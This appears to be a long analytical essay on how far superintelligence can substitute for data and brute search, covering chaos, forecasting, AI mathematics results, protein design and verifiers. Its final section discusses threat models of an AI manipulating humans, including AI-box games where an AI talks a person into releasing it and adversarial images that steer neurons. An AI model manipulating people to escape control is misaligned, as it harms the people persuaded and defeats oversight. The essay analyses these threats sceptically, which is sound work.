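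His claim about the apple is therefore that a superintelligence would think of the right theory very early, which is plausible. But it would need different data to choose that theory over Newton's, such as the orbit of Mercury, which shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. Similarly, the people in his story spend years with two theories that fit the first grid, and they need a second grid to decide between them. The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks a small amount of data can't reveal much, but it doesn't help when the fact we want has left no trace in the data.

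### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. AI Impacts argues that no real superintelligence could be omniscient in this way, because it would know the present only approximately. In a *chaotic* system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so approximate knowledge of the present is only enough to predict the near future.

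The calculation for pinball uses a simplified table with three disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has radius R and is at least a distance L from the others. There is no friction, the ball loses no energy when it bounces, and the player tries to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's centre. It strikes the disk where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with

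b = R sin θ,

and bounces off at an angle of 2θ to the path it came in on. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to the side. It strikes where the tilt differs by

dθ = db / (R cos θ).

The two balls leave in directions that differ by 2dθ, so after travelling a distance L they are about 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new gap is at least 2L/R times the old one.

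With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the gap grows at least fivefold at every bounce. If it starts at 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

5^12 × 10^-10 m ≈ 2.4 cm.

This is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it completely.

| Uncertainty at the start | Bounces until it exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
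| 1 micron | 7 |
| 10^-10 m (an atom) | 12 |
| 10^-15 m (roughly a proton) | 20 |

To predict one more bounce, the player has to know the starting position five times more precisely. To predict 24 bounces instead of 12, the player would have to know it 244 million times more precisely, to within a distance thousands of times smaller than a proton.

The player already knows how to do the calculation, so more thought doesn't help. Anyone with a ruler and compass can draw the ball's path from an exact starting point. But the player lacks the later digits of that starting point, and each bounce uses up about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) of them. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation can supply digits that nobody measured.

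AI Impacts says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, but the limit is much finer for something as heavy as a pinball. The principle limits the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, so a heavier object can have a more precise position and velocity. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the best compromise between the two is around 10^-17 metres, and gravitational-wave detectors already measure the movements of heavy mirrors more finely than that. In theory, then, the limit is about 22 bounces. This correction still supports the main argument, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

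### Steering instead of predicting

A player who can nudge the ball during the game needs much less information. Suppose the player can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and push it back towards the intended path. The remaining error grows to half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the player corrects it again, so the ball stays within half a millimetre of its path throughout the game. Without the nudges, the same error would exceed the radius of a disk after four bounces.

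Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 how to do this for chaotic systems in general. Such a system usually has many repeating motions, but they are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. The controller waits until the system comes close to one of these motions, then holds it there with small, well-timed adjustments. Chaos helps because it gives a tiny push a large effect.

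The controller still needs at least 2.3 bits of information per bounce on the pinball table but can collect it during the game, whereas someone predicting the whole game needs all of it at the start.

According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), controlling a system through feedback requires the controller to act on the same things that the system's own disturbances act on, and to do so before the errors have grown too large. A controller who loses contact with the system can no longer control it.

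In a common kind of story about superintelligence, the AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, which sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and ends with the AI's factories covering the Earth. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous, because some step will depend on a chaotic system that no intelligence can predict. This objection is strong if the AI speaks only once, but much weaker if it can watch what happens and speak again.

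### Is the brain chaotic?

If brains amplify tiny uncertainties as the pinball table does, some human behaviour is unpredictable even in principle. AI Impacts investigated whether they do, relying largely on a 2003 review of the experimental evidence. It rejected the strong claim that nobody could predict people's long-run behaviour, because we often predict it well in advance. It found the evidence for a weaker claim, that some brain activity is chaotic and makes some behaviour unpredictable, "less clear than we had hoped".

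The evidence of chaos is better for small parts of the nervous system than for the whole. Single neurons and the retina can both behave chaotically under fairly natural conditions. If a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeats every two flashes, above 12 it repeats every four, and above 15 it is chaotic. For the whole brain, researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings of normal activity show chaos or some kind of noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and uncertainty about what comes next doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

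At that rate, someone who knew the state of the brain to one part in a million would lose track of it in six to ten seconds, because an error grows a millionfold in about 20 doublings. Better instruments would add a few seconds.

To make behaviour unpredictable in principle, though, the uncertainty would have to grow from atoms up through molecules and cells to the whole brain. If it averaged out at any of these levels, a good enough model of the levels above could ignore it. The investigators think an unbroken chain is likely for at least some important part of the brain in some circumstances, but they admit that this is hard to show. They still conclude that completely predicting or controlling a brain is impossible. The evidence supports this only if we take "completely" very literally.

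AI Impacts also infers that people would be harder to manipulate than we might have thought. But a manipulator needs only a likely response, and the odds of different outcomes in a chaotic system are often predictable. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis suggesting that chaos may even help the brain estimate probabilities.

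An input can also make chaotic tissue more regular. In the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smell, neurons normally fire chaotically. When the rabbit smells an odor it has learned, the firing settles into a steady rhythm that differs for each odor. Chaos in a resting brain is therefore weak evidence that the brain's response to a particular sight or sound is unpredictable.

### When only an experiment will do

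An optimiser that lacks a fact can often find it. Suppose one of 1,000 bottles contains a harmful bacterium, and a laboratory test takes a week to detect it. A technician who tests the bottles one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. A cleverer technician mixes drops from half of the bottles and tests the mixture to learn which half contains the bad bottle. By halving the remaining bottles in this way each time, the technician finds it in ten tests.

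That still takes ten weeks, because each test depends on the result of the one before. An even cleverer technician labels each bottle with a different ten-digit number made of zeros and ones. The first mixture contains drops from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests can run at once, and the results give the digits of the bad bottle's number, so good planning has cut nearly ten years of work to a week.

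Intelligence can't reduce the number of tests much further. Each test has two possible results, so nine tests can produce at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations, too few to distinguish 1,000 bottles. A superintelligence would need fewer tests only if it had some other clue, for example that one faulty machine had filled eight of the bottles. Three tests would then be enough. It would still have to wait a week for the bacteria to grow, unless it invented a faster test.

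Chance also increases the number of observations needed. The error in an average of n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. A simple trial needs about 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of telling a drug that cures 52 per cent of patients from one that cures 50 per cent. A better designer could reduce that number by choosing patients who are more alike or finding an earlier sign of recovery, but some patients would still have to take the drug.

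In weather forecasting, it can be hard to tell whether errors come from a lack of intelligence or a lack of observations. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington tested how far ahead GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model, could forecast if it started from a better description of the atmosphere. For its 2020 forecasts, they adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts matched the weather that had followed as closely as possible. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days, although the accepted limit was about two weeks.

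Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the adjustments used the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. Some of the adjustments also compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21 per cent at most. The result also doesn't prove that the real atmosphere is predictable for a month. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so a model of this kind can make the weather look more predictable than it is.

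A smarter forecaster could still have made part of the improvement. On average over the year, the adjustments formed a broad, consistent pattern, and a forecaster who recognised it could correct for it in advance without new instruments. But where the adjustments changed from day to day because of winds and clouds that had left no trace in the measurements, a forecaster would have needed more measurements.

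## How far real problems let intelligence replace brute search

If an artefact exists and the available information is enough to identify it, whether an optimiser can reach it depends on how much of the search space it can skip. David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, raised this question in an online forum discussion with two examples from board games. One is move 37, a famous surprise move by the Go program AlphaGo, which he takes as a product of insight. The other is the table a chess program consults near the end of a game, which people can produce only by exhaustive search.

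Manheim wanted to know which example resembles the problems that matter, such as designing a virus or a tiny machine. If move 37 is typical, a superintelligence could do things humans can't understand. If the tables are typical, it would have to search an exponentially growing space, which would be infeasible for it too.

### Move 37 and the endgame tables

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly four billion sequences. AlphaGo used one neural network, trained on human games, to suggest moves, and another to estimate who was winning. It then looked ahead along the most promising lines.

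Move 37 of the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts rarely play so early. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose it with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. AlphaGo needed search as well as insight to find the move, because the network that imitated humans would not have chosen it. The search examined only a minute fraction of the possible continuations.

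A chess endgame table lists every position with only a few pieces left and the result of perfect play from each. Programs build it by working backwards from checkmate, the same method that solves tic-tac-toe. The tables for seven pieces cover more than 400 trillion positions. In one of these, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force mate, and grandmasters can't explain the purpose of most of them.

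Gwern replied to Manheim that there may be nothing to explain. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, is a small self-contained idea, but the moves in the table are right only because of how the entire tree of continuations turns out. Gwern thinks probably no mind, however intelligent, could understand them more simply. Manheim answered that this was his point, since intelligence gives little advantage where only exhaustive search produces the answer. Another participant suggested there might be an elegant way of looking at these endgames that nobody has found yet.

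Such tables certainly contain some pattern, or the checkers team could not have compressed theirs so much. But a compressor works on a finished table, and a pattern that helps to shorten a table may not help in building it.

Gwern's view also has some support from mathematics. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to determine who wins a chess position grows exponentially with the size of the board, and J. M. Robson proved the same for a common version of Go in 1983. In this sense, the games in Manheim's two examples are equally hard. The examples differ mainly in how good the answer has to be. An endgame table must give the right result for every position, while AlphaGo only needed to play better than Lee, and nobody has proved that its move 37 was the best one available.

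Manheim's question also combines whether we could understand a solution with whether anyone could find it, and one can be hard when the other is easy. A trained neural network is fairly easy to find by following a gradient but very hard to understand. Finding three cubes that add up to 42 took an enormous computer search, but checking them takes only school arithmetic. An optimiser's chance of success depends only on how hard the solution is to find.

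### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, combines insight with brute search. The user supplies a verifier that scores any proposed object. A language model rewrites some of the better programs in a pool, the verifier scores the objects the new versions produce, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve, a system that searches by changing computer code, on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Most involved finding an object with some extreme property, such as a network with as many links as possible but no triangles. The obvious method is to start with a random network and keep making small changes that improve it. This often ends at a messy network that no small change can improve. The best networks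 tend to be ones that a short program can generate, so small changes to a program are more likely to lead to one.

For the harder problems, AlphaEvolve's programs search for the object instead of building it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A single slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

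AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of the 67 problems and improved on it for several. It didn't match the best known solution on others, and it sometimes did poorly when the score didn't improve smoothly as candidates got closer to a solution. Georgiev and colleagues add that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, though not as quickly across so many problems. Georgiev's team needed, on average, at most a few hours to set up each problem.

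They also measured how far extra search could make up for a weaker model. On a fairly simple problem, they compared a strong language model with one that cost about 15 times less for the text it read and 30 times less for the text it wrote. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less overall, and a few dollars' worth of calls was enough to beat the published result. The difference in the number of calls tended to grow with the difficulty of the problem. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions, so brute search was a poor substitute for intelligence there.

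### Kissing numbers

When a search stops making progress, it may have found the best possible solution or may just be stuck. The *kissing number* problem shows how to tell the difference. It asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is 6, which is easy to check with coins. In three dimensions, Isaac Newton thought it was 12, while David Gregory suspected 13. Gregory's guess was reasonable because twelve balls around a thirteenth leave a lot of loose space. Newton was not proved right until 1953.

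Mathematicians ask the same question in higher dimensions, where a point has more than three coordinates. Each outer sphere's position can be described by an arrow of length 1 pointing towards it from the centre. The spheres don't overlap if every two arrows are at least 60 degrees apart, which means their inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is at most ½. A computer can quickly check an arrangement of 604 spheres by calculating all 182,106 inner products.

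To show that an arrangement can't be improved, somebody has to prove that no larger one exists. Vladimir Levenshtein did this for eight dimensions in 1979, as did Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane independently. Their proof uses the polynomial

f(t) = (t + 1)(t + ½)² t² (t − ½),

which is never positive when t is between −1 and ½. Suppose there are N arrows, and add up f(t) over all N² ordered pairs, where t is the inner product of the pair. Pairs of different arrows add nothing positive. Each arrow paired with itself has t = 1 and adds f(1) = 2.25, so the total is at most 2.25N.

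For polynomials of a special class that includes f, the total also can't be less than N² times the average of f over the sphere. In eight dimensions this average is 0.009375, so

0.009375 N² ≤ 2.25 N, and therefore N ≤ 240.

A highly symmetrical arrangement called the E8 lattice has exactly 240 spheres. No intelligence will ever fit in another.

A similar proof settles the problem in 24 dimensions, but in most dimensions the largest known arrangement is still smaller than the lowest proven upper bound.

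| Dimension | Best arrangement found | Proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 240 | 240 |
| 11 | 604 | 868 |
| 12 | 841 | 1,355 |
| 24 | 196,560 | 196,560 |

In 11 dimensions, the record kissing number stood at 582 for roughly 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov, then a doctoral student at Aalto University, raised it to 592 in 2022 using highly symmetrical arrangements. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* credits him with records in three different dimensions and AI with only one, which AlphaEvolve set in 2025 by raising his 592 to 593. *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) includes a table that lists the upper bound for 11 dimensions as 868.

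The current record of 604 comes from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents work on open problems, see each other's best solutions and discuss them. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents found it. One agent submitted an arrangement of 594 spheres with very slight overlaps. Another used a standard numerical method to reduce the measure of error from about 10^-10 to 10^-50. After suitable scaling, most of the inner products were then extremely close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. Rounding them produced an exact arrangement with no overlaps.

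The same technique soon reached 600 but got no further. An agent compared the arrangements from 594 to 600 and found that they all shared 496 of their arrows. This shared structure led the agents to a larger family of exact arrangements, including one with 604 that the numerical search had missed. The platform opened on 19 March 2026, and Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) announced the record on 13 April.

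The record in 12 dimensions had looked even more like the maximum. It stood at 840 from 1971 until June 2026, despite enormous improvements in computers and search methods. Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026), in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*, studied how the known arrangements of 840 fit together. Most consist of the same 720 arrows plus two blocks of 60. They found they could vary most of each block continuously while keeping the other arrows fixed, which gave infinitely many different arrangements of 840. They used what they had learned to choose better starting points for a numerical search, and found an arrangement of 841.

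Fifty-five years of failure had therefore reflected the choice of starting points more than the number of spheres that fit. We still don't know whether 605 spheres are possible in 11 dimensions, though we know that 869 are not.

Using structure may also lead to further records. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) sets a new record in all 13 dimensions. Its search chooses among up to 4,000 images at a time, and adding one line to a shared class of lines improves all 13 results.

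### Sixty-eight problems of Erdős

The kissing number records are successes that people chose to report, so we can't use them to judge how often AI fails. To measure that, we need a list of problems fixed in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides one, taken from the hundreds of questions posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, whose solutions would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

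Each AI had one attempt to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The limit was $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Bloom and his colleague Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved three more conjectures, for a total of five, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the three was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers,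 the largest can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

Repeated attempts gave very uneven results. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. This split would have been extremely unlikely if every conjecture had the same odds of being solved. More attempts did help a little, since two of the five solved conjectures were solved in only one of three tries. For most of the list, trying again with the same model and a similar budget didn't help.

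Some of the other conjectures were within AI's reach, however. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the list, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. So at least twelve conjectures that Astra had failed to solve by the start of September were solved within two months.

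Early in 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, a database of AI attempts put the success rate at 1 or 2 per cent, mostly on the easier Erdős problems. Seventeen of 68 hard ones is a remarkable advance, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the first is a share of attempts and the second is a share of problems that anybody has solved by any means. We would need to know how many attempts each success took, and what they cost, to tell how much of the advance came from better insight and how much from more search. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies often leave this information out.

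First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research, publishes its costs. In October, GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven of ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that uses Astra but spends much more computation, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much. In the previous round, ProofCouncil had spent $3,200 to solve seven of ten. The rounds used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but within months a single model had matched that score for about a ninetieth of the price. On this evidence, improving the systems helped far more than spending more on computation.

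### Designing proteins

Testing a new medicine requires a laboratory, whereas a mathematician can check a kissing arrangement on a laptop. Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein in the body, and biologists want to design new proteins that do this. A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has about 10^130 possible sequences.

In 2023 Joseph Watson, David Juergens and colleagues at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, a neural network that designs the shape of a protein. To design a protein that binds to a target molecule, it starts with random positions next to the target and removes the randomness step by step until it has a plausible shape. A second network chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape. A third predicts how the chain will fold, and the designers discard any that look unlikely to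 work. For each of five targets, the team made and tested fewer than 100 of the remaining designs. About 19 per cent bound to their target, roughly 100 times the success rate of the group's earlier method.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo did better on some targets in 2024. The share of its designs that bound ranged from 9 to 88 per cent across seven targets, but none bound to an eighth, TNF-alpha, which plays a part in several autoimmune diseases.

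In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated that about one in 10^11 random proteins binds ATP, a small molecule that cells use for energy. Binding a protein is a different task, so this is only a loose comparison with the results above, but a method that succeeds once in five tries avoids a huge number of failed attempts.

The networks could do this because they had learned from some 200,000 protein structures, which laboratories had spent decades working out, so much of the slow work was already done. A designer can't take the same shortcut where nobody has collected such data.

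The hit rates also measure success only at the quickest part of developing a medicine, which is finding a protein that binds to its target in a test. Such a protein may still fail as a medicine because it is poisonous, the body destroys it, or the target has little to do with the disease. BIO, an American trade group for biotechnology, found that drugs entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 had only about an 8 per cent chance of approval, and that the process took about ten years.

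### Cheap and costly verifiers

AlphaEvolve, EinsteinArena and the Erdős conjectures all involve problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the organisers chose them partly for that reason. Success on these problems may not carry over to medicine or politics.

The most obvious difference is the amount of feedback. A program that needs a million checks, one after another, will finish in 17 minutes if each takes a millisecond, but in about 19,000 years if each takes a week. A laboratory that runs 1,000 tests at a time could finish in 19 years, but each test would have fewer earlier results to build on. Researchers whose tests are this slow can't combine a little insight with a great deal of search, as AlphaEvolve does, so they have to rely more on insight or existing data.

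Verifiers that are slow or expensive to run are often unreliable as well. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, and a quick computer test passes every good candidate but also 5 per cent of the bad ones. About 51 of every 1,000 candidates will pass, and only one of those will work. An exact check of a kissing arrangement doesn't let bad candidates through in this way. But EinsteinArena's organisers still had to correct their verifiers when agents exposed numerical mistakes, because the difference between spheres that touch and spheres that overlap can be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect.

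Greater intelligence is more valuable when tests are costly and unreliable, provided it can come up with better candidates. If a smarter designer raised the proportion of good candidates from one in 1,000 to one in 10, the share of candidates passing the same test that actually work would rise from 2 per cent to about 69 per cent. But it is unclear how the designer would become that good without the feedback that cheap tests provide. People who expect intelligence to replace search think general understanding, learned elsewhere, will be enough, while sceptics think skill in a field comes mostly from practice in it.

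Even in mathematics, answers are rarely easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the great majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, rather than an object such as a graph that is hard to find but easy to check. Proofs are also easy to check in Lean, but someone has to write them in Lean first. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it depended on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. First Proof accepts ordinary written proofs, and needed thirty expert reviewers meeting over two days to grade the answers to ten problems.

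Manheim's own examples are much harder to check. A treatment that reverses ageing might have side effects that take decades to appear, and he wonders whether a superintelligence could rule them out without a trial lasting that long. He also asks whether a superintelligence could manipulate people well enough to bring about any social outcome it wanted. Nobody can exactly check such a plan, or an image meant to seize control of a viewer, before trying it, so the superintelligence would need to be right about people from the start.

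### Evidence that would settle it

The best test would give the same problems to models of different ability and count how many checks each needed to find a solution. A better model would need far fewer checks on problems like move 37, but about as many as any other model on problems like the endgame tables. We can't learn which kind is more common in practice from theorems about the average of all possible problems or from P versus NP, so we need to collect data.

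An impressive result is hard to interpret without such comparisons. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that OpenAI had probably tried many Erdős problems before finding one its model could solve, and that a mathematician got an older, publicly available model to reproduce the result. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* makes a similar point about ten results that OpenAI announced in August, at least one of which other models could also produce once people knew which problem to try. Choosing the right problem is a large part of the search, so a fair test would have to include the effort spent on the wrong problems.

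The problems would also need to have solutions. If every model fails at an open problem, we can't tell whether it is too hard for them or has no solution. First Proof avoids this by using problems that its contributors have already solved but not published. Each of the ten was solved by at least one system in October, but all ten were known to have solutions of 12 pages or less, so insight was likely to work on them. A harder test would include problems whose only known solutions came from enormous searches and were kept secret until the test was over. If better models kept finding those solutions with a small fraction of the original effort, Manheim's worry about endgame tables would be much less convincing.

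When checking a solution is expensive, the equivalent is a list of protein targets chosen in advance, with the same small number of laboratory tests for each system and all failures published. The most informative targets would be those like TNF-alpha, where an earlier system found nothing. Steady gains on targets with little existing data would suggest that understanding carries over from one problem to another. If the gains came only on targets with plenty of data, that would suggest that intelligence still depends on people first doing the slow work of collecting it.

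## Whether words or images exist that can take control of a person

No known image can take control of a person, so the evidence comes from things with milder effects, such as flashing lights, altered photographs and persuasive chatbots. How relevant this evidence is to mind control depends on how much control we mean, so it helps to separate four claims.

| Grade | Claim |
|---|---|
| Harm | Some input injures some of the people who perceive it. |
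| Nudge | Some input changes people's beliefs or choices a little, on average. |
| Personal control | An agent that has studied one person closely, and can talk to them for a long time, can reliably get them to do a thing it has chosen. |
| Universal control | A single input makes anyone who perceives it do a chosen thing. |

A strong cognitive hazard belongs in the last row. An input that controlled everyone would certainly nudge them, so universal control implies that nudges exist, but nudges don't imply universal control. Let S be the claim that universal control exists and N the claim that nudges do. Because S implies N, Bayes' rule reduces to

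P(S | N) = P(S) / P(N).

Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance that words or images can take control of a person, and is already 95 per cent sure that they can nudge people. Proof that nudges exist should raise the first figure to only about 1.05 per cent. A huge trial of persuasion can therefore matter a great deal for elections and still be very weak evidence that words or images can take control of someone. We learn more from how large the effects are, and how fast they grow as the search for more effective words and images improves.

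### Yudkowsky's argument from insecurity

The last question in Yudkowsky's quiz is what a superintelligence could cause in a human mind by talking to it. Soberskeptic sees no evidence that any mind could influence people more than con artists, politicians and prophets do. People are also stubborn, and can decide in advance to refuse whatever the machine asks.

Oldhand compares the threat to a security researcher, who treats the target as a system of parts and looks for inputs that it will process in a way its owner never intended. Oldhand thinks Soberskeptic is instead picturing a human persuader, whose reasons the listener can reject. Oldhand suggests security conditions for a mind, like those that engineers prove about programs. A secure mind would never accept an invalid argument or enter a state in which it endangers itself or others. Its mistakes would be random and particular to that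 person, so no bad idea could spread from one person to the next. No human brain comes close to meeting these conditions. A superintelligence with a detailed model of someone's brain could examine far more of the brain's possible sequences of states than that person could, and Oldhand finds it absurd that it would find none of them useful.

A person's stubbornness might even be used to control them. According to Oldhand, a superintelligence could steer a stubborn person into deciding that no input can defeat them and that they can therefore safely keep talking to it, and the person would feel they had won. Yudkowsky also cites the AI-box games, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, but the transcripts are unpublished.

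The brain's lack of guarantees is a good argument against anyone who thinks they are immune. It is much weaker evidence for control, because a system can fail in many ways that are no use to an attacker. Security researchers distinguish an input that crashes a program from one that makes the program carry out the attacker's instructions. Crashes are far more common, because control requires leaving the program in one particular state rather than any broken one. A seizure is like a crash. The lack of guarantees makes harm and nudges likely, but it doesn't show that somebody else can choose the result.

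People who attack software also have advantages that nobody has with brains. They can run a private copy of the program, try a million inputs on it and restart it after each failure. Any flaw they find is also present in every other copy.

Soberskeptic's best reply is that some secret series of words might make a particular person do a particular thing, but even a superintelligence couldn't work it out by reading that person's social media profile. The objection is to condition I, information. A million words of somebody's messages, at about 1.5 bits a letter, hold less than ten million bits. The brain that wrote them has something like 10^14 connections, so most of its details have left no trace in the messages.

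Yudkowsky's side can answer that most of the details don't matter, that all human brains follow a common plan, and that every reply in a conversation brings new information, which an agent can use to adjust what it says next. This answer works well for control tailored to one person, but not for a picture on a wall, which can't adjust to each viewer.

### Flashing lights

Harm is the only grade of effect that nobody disputes. According to Jordan and Vanderheiden's *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (2024), about 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. In these people, certain flashing lights or patterns make a large group of neurons in the visual part of the brain fire at the same time, and the mechanisms that normally stop this from spreading may not work properly.

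On 16 December 1997, a flashing sequence in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent 685 Japanese children to hospital. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76 per cent of the cases were first seizures. An official inquiry found that more than 10 per cent of all viewers had some symptom, such as a headache or dizziness.

In *Pokémon Contagion*, Radford and Bartholomew argue that epilepsy explains only a tiny fraction of the more than 12,000 cases of sick children that newspapers counted. They attribute most of the rest to mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through anxiety and suggestion. If they are right, alarming news about the cartoon made far more children ill than the cartoon did, and such news would also be a mild cognitive hazard.

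Since then people have used flashing images as weapons. Attackers posted them on the Epilepsy Foundation's forums in 2008, and the journalist Kurt Eichenwald had a seizure when he opened one on Twitter. In 2023 Britain made it a crime to send such images in order to harm a person with epilepsy. Looking away isn't a reliable defence, because a viewer may see nine frames of a video before they can react.

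All of this harms a small minority. Doctors test for photosensitivity by flashing bright lamps at patients while recording their brain activity, and they have had decades to learn which flashes trigger a response. Jordan and Vanderheiden give estimates of 0.3 to 8 per cent for the share of the population whose brains would respond abnormally, and many of those people never have a seizure. At least 92 per cent of people therefore seem to be safe from stimuli that doctors chose for their strength. This is fairly good evidence that no simple flash affects everyone, but weaker evidence about video in general, because regular flashes are a tiny part of what a screen can show. *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026) points out that short videos and virtual-reality headsets already produce stimuli that nobody foresaw when writing broadcasting codes.

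### Pictures designed by computer

Neural networks that recognise images can be fooled by tiny changes to an image. Someone with access to the network can calculate how its answer depends on the brightness of each pixel, then adjust every pixel slightly to push the network towards a wrong answer. The network may then confidently label an elephant as a clock, while a person still sees an elephant with faint noise.

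In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether image changes designed to fool neural networks also affect people. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, they showed two versions of the same photograph for as long as the participant liked. For example, they might alter one version of a picture of something else to make networks classify it as a cat, then ask which version looked more like a cat. No pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and in the subtlest pictures the limit was 2. People's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks' classifications, by between 3 and 7 percentage points.

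The researchers could detect this effect only because the question had no sensible answer. Both versions showed the same object, so only the alteration could lead people to choose one over the other. When people can say what is in a picture, they name the object and ignore the alteration, whereas the networks change their answer completely.

Other researchers doubt that people and networks respond to adversarial images in similar ways. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often guess how a machine would label strange images designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that the agreement was weak and fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. That dispute mostly concerns images much odder than Veerabadran's, so it does not refute the small bias found with those images.

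Experiments that recorded directly from monkeys' brains have produced much larger effects. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT recorded neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in three macaques. As *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes, they showed the animals 640 ordinary greyscale scenes and used an image-recognition network to model how each recording site responded. A computer then designed pictures that the model predicted would excite a chosen site. The pictures look like swirling textures and typically drove the chosen sites about 40 per cent harder than natural scenes did.

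DiCarlo's group has since done this at the highest stage of the visual system, using nearly invisible changes to ordinary photographs. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from about ten sites in a monkey's brain one day, fitted the model overnight and showed the monkey the altered photographs the next day. One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. Across four experiments, the intended effect was typically about two and a half times as large as the side effect on the other recorded sites.

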